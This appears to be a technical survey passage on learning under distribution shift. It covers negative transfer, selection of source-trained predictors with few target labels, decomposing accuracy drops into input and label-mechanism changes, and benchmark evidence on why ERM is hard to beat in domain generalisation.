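Suppose a learner pools 50,000 source examples with 100 target examples in which Y usually equals X. If Y is a coin toss in the source, the learner's predictions stay close to 50% and its target risk stays close to 0.69. If Y is usually the opposite of X in the source, the learner gives Y = X a probability of 10.2%, and its target risk is 2.07. Even with 5,000 target examples, its risk would still be 1.60. Learning from the original 100 target examples alone would give a risk of about 0.34.

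Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found losses of a similar size in a simulation where the target's label was the last digit of a product and no source position multiplied two numbers. ERM on the combined data had a loss 1 to 2 higher than target-only learning, so it typically gave the correct digit a probability roughly three to seven times lower. Recording which domain each example came from did not prevent this, and the gap remained with 5,000 target examples.

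Trusting a wrong list of matches between mechanisms can be just as harmful. In the earlier test with a corrupted discrepancy oracle, the method that relied on the oracle did worse than pooling all the data. A method that ignored the oracle and used the 100 target examples to search for matches did almost as well as one with a correct oracle.

### Letting target labels decide

In the simplest version of that method, the learner decides only whether to use the source. As in the earlier choice among several sources, it fits candidates with half of the n target examples and selects between them on the other half. There are two candidates, one fitted with the source data and one without.

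If the domains share the mechanism, the candidate with source data benefits from the large source sample. Otherwise, the one without it is about as good as target-only learning with half the data. The learner may pick the wrong one by chance, so selection has a price. With probability at least 1 − δ, it adds at most

√(ln 2 / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

to the risk, apart from a constant that depends on how large a single loss can be. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.26.

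In the coin-toss example, the guarantee adds 0.26, which is too much to be useful. Target-only learning has to estimate just two probabilities, and its excess risk with 100 examples is only about 0.01, so the guarantee does not rule out negative transfer.

Selection is more attractive when learning from target data alone is difficult. In the earlier subtraction example, the target used different inputs from the source, and a full table for three input digits and a label has 10,000 entries. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim count 98 candidate predictors for a learner that doesn't know which inputs matter or in what order. Choosing among them adds an excess error of order √(ln 98 / n), or 0.21 for 100 examples, and this would be the same if each variable had a thousand possible values instead of ten.

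In simulations, the method needed fewer examples than these bounds suggest. It matched the fully informed method after about 15 target examples when the label was one step away from the inputs. On longer chains with all intermediate values visible, about five were enough. In the multiplication test, where no source mechanism matched, it did as well as target-only learning without prior information that the source was useless for that step.

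### Fast and slow adaptation

For a chain of mechanisms, the learner has to search over the possible matches and causal diagrams, and their number grows quickly with the length T of the chain. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim bound the price of selection by a quantity of order

√(T³ ln T / n).

They then define L as the length of the shortest chain of source mechanisms that predicts the target correctly. If L is small compared with the cube root of n, the number of target examples, the penalty is small and adaptation is fast. If L is larger, the guarantee is weak. The threshold is about 10 positions for a thousand target examples and 100 for a million.

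The greatest common divisor shows why the chain's length matters. If the source includes subtraction but not remainders, the chain for numbers below 100 has 300 positions. With remainders it has 21, which makes T³ almost 3,000 times smaller. For the longer chain, the guarantee is no better than the one for learning the divisor directly from target examples.

Knowing whether a target mechanism can be composed from source mechanisms is not very informative by itself. Some sets of basic operations can be combined to produce any rule, much as copies of a single kind of logic gate can be wired together to compute any Boolean function. If the source contains such a set, every target prediction is transportable by some chain of these operations, but the chain may be so long that finding it takes more target data than learning the prediction directly.

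The cube root comes from an upper bound, so it marks where the guarantee runs out, not where learning fails. The bound is also looser than it needs to be. In Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's proof, the logarithm of the number of candidates is of order T² ln T, not T³ ln T, which would raise the threshold to about the square root of n. For a neural version of the method that learns the source's structure in advance, they count fewer candidates and obtain T ln T. With 10 positions and a thousand target examples, the terms in the bound for T³ ln T, T² ln T and T ln T are about 1.5, 0.48 and 0.15, ignoring constants.

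The search method kept its advantage in the earlier experiment on chains of up to 64 positions, even though the threshold for that experiment's 100 target examples is less than five. The target examples probably made the search easier because they included the intermediate values, which let a learner choose a match for each step separately.

### How different the candidates are

The price of selection can be much lower when the candidates differ clearly in quality. Kostin and colleagues prove this for linear regression with squared error, where each candidate is a predictor trained on the source with a different subset of the features. They illustrate the problem with a label that has two causes and two effects:

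- Y := X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 := Y + noise
- X4 := Y + noise

X1, X2 and each noise term have variance 1. In the target, X1, X2 and X3 are higher by an amount t, while the mechanism of X4 stays the same. Something similar could happen in skin cancer diagnosis if one symptom looks different in a population with a different skin tone and another does not.

| Features used | Risk in the target |
|---|---|
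| X1 | 2 + t² |
| X1 and X2 | 1 |
| X1, X2 and X4 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 + t²/9 |

When t is below about 1.22, the predictor with all four features has the lowest risk, even though the mechanism of X3 has changed. Above that, the best predictor uses X1, X2 and X4.

This may not be detectable from source data. If two sources differ only in the average of X1, invariant causal prediction returns X1 alone, and invariant risk minimisation uses all four features. For both, the target risk grows without limit as t increases. However, the subset X1, X2 and X4 also passes the invariance test, so one could select it using a few target labels.

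The margin of a candidate is the difference between its target risk and that of the best candidate. For M candidates and n target examples, Kostin and colleagues show that the learner can reject the worse candidates if their margins are at least of order

ln M / n,

provided that the best candidate is accurate enough and the source sample is large. Keeping the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out data may require margins of order √(ln M / n). With 512 candidates and 100 target examples, these thresholds are 0.06 and 0.25, ignoring constants.

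The lower threshold is possible because the learner averages candidates before rejecting any. Under squared error, the average of two predictors f and g has the risk

½·R(f) + ½·R(g) − ¼ · average of (f − g)².

The last term is the gain from averaging f and g, which the learner gives up by choosing only one of them. This gain is large when f and g make very different predictions, but when their predictions are similar, it hardly matters which one the learner uses.

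The full procedure has two stages:

1. Fit a target-only predictor and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, return the target-only predictor.
2. Average the remaining candidates, giving more weight to those with lower target error, and discard any whose predictions are too far from the average. Repeat until the set stops shrinking.

The first stage protects against negative transfer even if the label's mechanism has changed and every source-trained candidate is poor, because the guarantee is never worse than the rate of target-only learning. That rate is of order d/n for d features. If the margins are large enough, the procedure instead achieves the excess risk of the best candidate.

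The procedure still needs at least about d·ln d target examples, but this number does not depend on the desired accuracy. Target-only learning needs about d/ε examples for an excess risk of ε. Ignoring constants, with ten features and ε = 0.01, that is about a thousand examples, compared with a few dozen for the procedure if one of the candidates is that accurate.

Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two candidates and unlimited source data. If n is below a constant divided by the margin, every method that picks one of the two has a fixed probability of picking the worse one on some problems. Methods that combine the candidates can still have an excess risk of at least an eighth of the margin. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree for two candidates, but it is not yet known whether the factor ln M is necessary for more than two.

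A moderate change is the most difficult case. In simulations of the example with two causes and two effects, the procedure did well with only four target examples when t was small, because the predictor with all four features was still accurate. It also did well when t was large, because the bad candidates made obvious errors. At intermediate values of t, the change was large enough to do harm but too small to detect, and the procedure did worse than the stable predictor that uses X1, X2 and X4. Adding candidates made this problem worse, while using eight target examples instead of four reduced it considerably.

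### Tests on real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a box with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. They predicted one sensor's reading from other variables. Each of the three sources had 10,000 examples, and in the target the experimenters had changed a setting that strongly affected the data. The candidates were the subsets of features that passed the test of invariant causal prediction across the sources.

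ERM on the source data had the highest target error. Invariant causal prediction used no target labels and did better than ERM, and the new procedure had a low error with only a few target labels. The new procedure beat ordinary held-out selection mainly when there were more target examples.

A second test used photographs from inside the tunnel, with the lamp's brightness as the label. CLIP converted each photograph into 512 numbers, and Kostin and colleagues trained 21 linear predictors on them, using three methods (ERM, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO) on every combination of three sources. When trained on all three sources, the methods gave very similar predictors with high target errors. Ordinary held-out selection suffered from negative transfer, even though the target-only predictor was one of its candidates. Only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate's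 accuracy to that of target-only learning as the number of target labels grew.

They also tried to predict one gene's activity in human cells from the activity of nine others. In the target data, researchers had suppressed a different gene. No subset of the nine features passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured genes affected the ones in the data. All 512 subsets were therefore candidates. Any advantage in this experiment comes from choosing well among predictors trained on the source data, not from causal knowledge.

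These tests support the procedure more than the exact theory. The theorem requires two constants to be large enough, but the experiments set them by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee this. The theorem also does not apply to the image predictors, because it covers subsets of features.

### Mechanisms that change only slightly

A discrepancy set records which mechanisms may differ, but not by how much. If the label is in the set, a change of one percentage point counts the same as a complete reversal, though the two affect the accuracy of predictions very differently. Predicting 50% has an excess risk of 0.368 when the true probability is 90%, but only 0.005 when it is 55%.

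Older theory takes the size of the change into account. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a bound by Ben-David and colleagues on the target error of a classifier trained in the source. Apart from sampling error, it is the sum of three terms:

- the lowest source error that any classifier in the family achieves
- the average difference between the source's and the target's labelling functions
- the distance between the two distributions of inputs

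A small change in the mechanism therefore adds only a small amount to the bound.

A source with a slightly different mechanism can even give a better estimate than a small sample from the target. Suppose radiologists at a hospital order a follow-up after 90% of scans with a large nodule, while those at a clinic order one after 85%. The mechanisms differ, so the hospital's rate is not transportable. Its squared error at the clinic is 0.05² = 0.0025. An estimate from n of the clinic's own scans with a large nodule has an expected squared error of 0.85 × 0.15 / n, which is higher than 0.0025 until n reaches 51. With 51 scans, averaging the two estimates halves the expected squared error of either.

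In general, if the source estimate is off by b and the target estimate has variance v, the best weight for the source is v/(v + b²). The weight falls gradually as target data accumulate, so the learner never has to make a yes-or-no decision about the source. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2010) derives a similar rule for weighting source and target error in training. The resulting bound is always at least as tight as the one for target-only learning. But b is unknown, and estimating it from a few target labels has the same uncertainty as selecting a candidate.

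Without target labels, the analyst has to assume a limit on the change. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al., 2021) uses the differences between the sources as a guide to how the target may differ. It applies to linear models in which each domain raises or lowers some variables by fixed amounts. The shifted variables can include the label and hidden causes, so no mechanism has to stay exactly the same.

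In its simplest form, the method splits a predictor's squared error into the scatter of the errors within each source and the square of the average error in each source. It multiplies the second part by a number γ and minimises the sum. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary ERM. A larger γ protects against shifts in the same directions as those between the sources, but up to √γ times as large.

For instance, suppose predictor A has a scatter of 1 and average errors of +0.5 and −0.5 in two sources, while predictor B has a scatter of 1.4 and average errors of +0.1 and −0.1. A is better when γ = 1, at 1.25 compared with 1.41, but B is better when γ = 4, at 1.44 compared with 2. The values for γ = 4 are also the risks the two predictors would have in a target that had shifted twice as far as the sources in the same direction.

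Anchor regression does not protect against a kind of change that is absent from the sources. In Kostin and colleagues' example, the two sources differ only in X1. The predictor with all four features has an average error of zero in both, so anchor regression would choose it for any γ from 1 upwards. That predictor would do badly if X3 shifted in the target. In the light-tunnel test, anchor regression did better than ERM on the source data, but worse than invariant causal prediction.

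Felekis and colleagues let the analyst state the limit directly. Their method concerns the effects of interventions, not the prediction of labels, and builds on causal abstraction, the study of maps between causal models of the same system. It works in three steps:

1. The analyst names the mechanisms that may differ and sets a limit on how far they and the noise may change.
2. The method finds a single map from the source to the target with the lowest worst-case error over all targets within the limit.
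3. It uses the remaining error to calculate an interval for the target effect.

As a much simplified example, suppose a respiratory therapy raises a recovery score by 2 points per dose in a city, and the effect of a dose can differ by at most 0.3 points in a rural region. The rural effect is then between 1.7 and 2.3 points. If the analyst also knows that the therapy cannot work better in the rural region, the range narrows to between 1.7 and 2. Felekis and colleagues found that knowing the direction of such differences made their intervals several times narrower.

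In tests on simulated data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the limit was large enough to allow for the actual change. Choosing that limit is difficult without target data. If the true effect of a dose in the rural region were 1.5 points, an analyst who had assumed a limit of 0.3 would get an interval that excluded it, and could not detect the mistake from the city's data.

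## How often the assumption holds in real data

Researchers usually test whether two domains share a label's mechanism by training a predictor in one domain and measuring its accuracy in the other, but accuracy is only indirect evidence about mechanisms.

Accuracy can fall on the target even when the mechanism is shared, because the target has harder or unfamiliar inputs or because a hidden cause is more common there. Accuracy can also stay the same when the mechanism has changed. Suppose radiologists at one hospital order a follow-up scan for 90% of patients with a large nodule and 30% of other patients, while at a second hospital the figures are 70% and 10%. At both hospitals, the best guess is that only patients with a large nodule get a follow-up. If half of the patients at each hospital have a large nodule, this guess is right 80% of the time at both.

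### Splitting a fall in accuracy by cause

An analyst with labelled target data can separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of a changed P(Y | X). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, do this with DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method by Cai and colleagues. It compares the two domains on the same mix of inputs. If an input x has probability p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target, its share of this mix is proportional to

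p(x)·q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

so only inputs that are reasonably common in both domains count for much. The method measures the accuracy of a source-trained predictor four times:

1. On the source examples.
2. On the source examples, weighted to match the shared mix. The labels still come from the source, so any change is due to the inputs.
3. On the target examples, weighted to match the same mix. The inputs are the same as in step 2, so any change is due to P(Y | X).
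4. On the target examples without weights. Any further change is due to the inputs.

Since p(x) and q(x) are unknown, Liu and colleagues train a classifier to predict which domain an input came from. If each domain has the same number of examples, the weight of a source example is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and the weight of a target example is proportional to the probability that it came from the source.

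For instance, suppose 20% of a hospital's scans and 80% of a clinic's show a large nodule. A predictor trained at the hospital is right for 95% of small nodules at the hospital and 90% at the clinic. For large nodules, it is right for 80% at the hospital and 70% at the clinic. The shared mix of nodules is half small and half large.

| Examples | Accuracy | Change | Due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 92% | | |
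| Hospital, shared mix | 87.5% | −4.5 points | inputs |
| Clinic, shared mix | 80% | −7.5 points | P(Y given X) |
| Clinic | 74% | −6 points | inputs |

Of the total fall of 18 points, 10.5 come from the inputs and 7.5 from the changed relation between scan and label.

The second part does not distinguish a changed mechanism from a hidden cause. In the earlier example with two drugs, where only doctors' prescribing differed, this method would attribute the higher failure rate on each drug to P(Y | X). Telling the two apart would require measuring the patients' genes and checking whether the difference disappeared within each genetic type. The split also depends on overlap between the source and target inputs. An input that occurs only in the target has no weight in the shared mix, so step 4 attributes any change in how its label arises to the inputs.

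### How often P(Y | X) changes in tabular data

Liu and colleagues applied the method to WhyShift, their collection of five tabular datasets from the US Census and traffic records. The domains are mostly states, cities or years. They compared 22 learning methods in over 86,000 configurations, and split the falls in accuracy for the best version of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The table shows seven pairs of domains that they chose to represent a range of shifts.

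| Prediction | Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
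| Income | mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by sampling different age groups within California, because none of the natural differences between places came mainly from the inputs.

In 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the fall. The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. This is a strong result about failures, but it does not show how often P(Y | X) changes between two places in general, because the count leaves out pairs where the predictor transferred well.

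Models seem to transfer much better between demographic groups. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group in each of five standard datasets, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured relative regret, which is the percentage by which a model's error rate on the smallest group exceeds that of the best model for that group. If the model's error rate is 15% and the best model's is 12%, for example, the relative regret is 25%. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, which suggests that the relation between features and label was largely the same across groups.

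The WhyShift figures do not measure how often mechanisms change either. Liu and colleagues conjecture that P(Y | X) changes mainly because features are missing. A person's income depends on the local economy as well as on education and occupation, so if the data omit the local economy, P(Y | X) can differ between two states even if the same mechanism sets incomes in both. Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast. For tables, it proposes using a language model to encode each row along with information about the place it came from, which can partly make up for the missing variables.

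### Tracing one failure

Liu and colleagues investigated the move from California to Puerto Rico more closely, as a simulated deployment. They trained a classifier on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then applied it to people in Puerto Rico. Once they had found that most of the fall in accuracy came from P(Y | X), they looked for the people affected:

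1. They fitted one model to the Californian labels and another to the Puerto Rican labels, both on the shared mix of inputs.
2. They trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed most.

The tree picked out people with a college education in business, management and educational jobs, so new labels would be most useful for this group. Liu and colleagues simulated collecting 250 labelled examples from this group instead of from the whole population, and recommend collecting either such targeted data or additional features that make P(Y | X) more stable. They describe the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The tree shows for whom the relation between features and income changed, but not whether the cause was a different mechanism or an unrecorded difference between the two economies.

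In the two medical cases from the first section, researchers had other evidence about the cause. Zech and colleagues' retraining experiment pointed to the link between hospital and disease, and Rozova and colleagues' shared annotation rules pointed to the nurses' wording and the mix of cases. In both cases the predictor relied on something that changed, but neither explanation requires a change in what counts as pneumonia or self-harm.

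### Image benchmarks with equal tuning

Methods built for domain generalisation are meant to avoid such failures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods, including ERM, on the seven image datasets in DomainBed, holding out each domain in turn and training on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

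How researchers choose the settings matters. Normally they use held-out examples from the sources, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing them with labelled target data, which breaks the rules of domain generalisation. An earlier version of the study, with nine methods, gives these accuracies:

| Method | Average of seven datasets, source-chosen settings | Colored MNIST, source-chosen settings | Colored MNIST, target-chosen settings |
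|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL (matches feature averages and correlations across domains) | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation did far better than ERM when its settings were chosen using target labels, but no better when they were chosen using source data. Colour predicts the label well in the sources, so settings that let the network use colour score better on held-out source examples. The method can find the stable relation, but source accuracy doesn't show which settings are right.

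The tuning procedure also helps explain why the results are so similar. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, for example when the weight of a penalty is zero. If those settings give the best accuracy on the source domains, tuning selects them, and the comparison is partly between ERM and itself.

Earlier studies had reported larger gains, often with smaller networks. With a larger network, ERM averaged 81.9% on four of the datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best previously published method on each. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues that uses shifts from practical applications, led to a similar conclusion. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim cite WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that existing methods do not consistently improve on ERM. They attribute this partly to the methods assuming a structure that does not match what real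 problems require.

*ERM++* (2023) raised the baseline again, finding that more careful tuning of ERM, including averaging network parameters, beat all the recent methods it considered on DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warned that the standard protocol risks leaking information about the test data, so some published accuracies may be too high.

A method can outperform ERM and still perform poorly. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs, ERM was right 47.2% of the time at locations it had not trained on, and the best of the nine methods reached 49.3%.

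### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared sets of features instead of algorithms. They took 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features by their relation to the label. For diabetes, where the domains are racial groups, the categories include:

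- *Causal:* features that almost certainly affect the label and that the label is unlikely to affect, such as education and past smoking.
- *Arguably causal:* the causal features, plus those that may affect the label or where the influence may run both ways, such as diet and obesity.
- *Anti-causal:* effects of the label, such as high blood pressure.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models with access to every feature had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

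In theory, causal features should make accuracy stable across domains but not necessarily high, so low accuracy alone would not count against them. But the causal models were not more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from source to target with all features than with causal features. The fall was smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the model just predicted the most common outcome.

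Anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the source domain, and they did extremely badly in the target domain in two of the five tasks that had them. Yet adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks. This fits the earlier example in which a stable effect of the label predicted it better than its causes did.

In eight tasks with enough source domains, causal algorithms such as invariant risk minimisation never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory is sound but that data like these are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions. They suggest that causal methods may do better on two medical tasks: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record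 system.

### Why ERM is so hard to beat

If P(Y | X) rarely changes, ERM already aims at the best predictor for the target domain, and other methods have little to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think this describes most of DomainBed. Apart from Colored MNIST, the domains change what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. Accuracy on Terra Incognita would then be low because the inputs are unfamiliar, which a search for invariant features may not solve. Nastl and Hardt offer a similar explanation for tabular data, where domains may differ only in how common each combination of features is. WhyShift is evidence that this explanation does not hold for tabular data in general, at least when a model is trained in one place and tested in a distant one.

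ERM could also win when some relations do change, because restricting a predictor to invariant features throws away information. Kostin and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why invariance methods often lose, the other being that the sources usually cannot identify the invariant features. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate the trade-off with simulated data:

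y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the source. (Read as a structural equation, this would make r a cause as well, so it is best read as a description of the data.) With all features, linear regression did better than with x alone when s stayed at 1 in the target, and worse when s became −1.

Which predictor has the lower error in the target depends on the size of the change. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. The squared error in the target is then 1 + s² for the predictor that uses only x and 1 + (1 − s)² for the one that uses both features.

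| Value of s in the target | Error with x only | Error with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The unstable feature is worth using as long as more than half of its effect remains, so ERM can succeed on a benchmark even if many relations have changed moderately. In seven tasks, Nastl and Hardt's causal models could do little more than guess the most common label, which is good evidence that lost information matters in practice.

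Machlanski and colleagues also question whether the causal features were the right ones. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models, they found that many features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most. Examples are place of birth and race for predicting income, and age for predicting public health insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. They infer that the classification was wrong or that unmeasured factors affect both the features and the label.

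Another possible explanation is that a second cause has become more common, which can change the relation between the label and the first cause. Suppose 10% of younger smokers and 30% of older smokers have a disease. If a quarter of smokers are older in one city and three quarters in another, the disease rate among smokers is 15% in the first and 25% in the second. Smoking is a cause in both cities, and a predictor that used both smoking and age would transfer perfectly.

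Nastl and Hardt tested whether errors in classifying features as causal could explain their results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Hardly any subset beat the full set of features. The exception was a task predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the target, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause. These checks make it unlikely that one misclassified feature explains the result. They are weaker evidence against larger errors, since 25 features have over 33 million subsets, and no subset of the recorded features can make up for an unrecorded cause.

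Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the problem lies in the benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the source are also more accurate in the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If relying on unstable shortcuts lowered target accuracy, some models would gain accuracy in the source and lose it in the target. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the pattern, so those datasets probably do not test what domain generalisation methods are designed to do. They recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

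Their audit explains why the methods show no advantage on these datasets, but it does not establish how common harmful shifts are elsewhere. Accuracy on the line would also appear if researchers had sampled real shifts fairly and few of them were harmful.

An average can also hide the harm. Suppose model A is right for 70% of ordinary target images and 60% of a group where a shortcut misleads, while model B is right for 85% and 40%. If the group makes up a fifth of the images, B has the higher overall accuracy, 76% compared with 68%, despite doing much worse on the group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found them. A search through many possible groups will turn up some by chance, but the images in these groups had something recognisable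 in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. High average accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that harmful shortcuts are absent.

WhyShift is a further test because it includes shifts where P(Y | X) is known to have changed. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy across models in the artificial age shift, but only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico and 4% for the move from California to Oregon. The ranking of methods also changed from one shift to another. These results support the view that conclusions from benchmarks with mild shifts do not carry over to severe ones, but they do not show that causal methods would perform best under severe shifts. Liu and colleagues also found that a small labelled sample from the target helped greatly in choosing a model.

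### Larger models and larger datasets

Many recent methods start from a model pretrained on web data, which has greatly raised accuracy on image benchmarks. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, point out that these gains may not come from better domain generalisation methods, which makes progress hard to interpret. The pretraining data may also include images much like those in the target, as with CLIP. Salaudeen, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

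Researchers can test the effect of scale more cleanly with tabular data, because they can vary the amount of training data and keep everything else fixed. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) did this for eight tasks, including delivery times, flight delays and bank fraud, with between 10,000 and about ten million training examples. The target data usually came from a later period. For flight delays, they trained models on data from 2016 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2024. They also held out examples from the training period as a control.

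More data improved predictions in the target on most tasks. But on several tasks, when examples from the training period were used to tune neural networks and decide when to stop training, adding data beyond about a million examples improved accuracy for that period and reduced it in the target. When the examples used for this were closer to the target, such as flights from 2023, target accuracy generally held steady or improved. Methods based on decision trees were less affected.

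A decline of this kind does not establish that the label's mechanism, P(Y | X), changed, even though more source data should eventually help if that mechanism is shared and overlap is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy move in opposite directions, and that larger datasets may make this worse.

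Rubachev and colleagues also tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models that take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the missing labels without further training. Recent versions made better use of large tables than earlier ones, in some cases improving up to about a million rows, even when the target differed from the source. Including labelled examples from closer to the target improved their predictions further, but on the tasks with stronger shifts, target accuracy still fell as the number of source examples grew.
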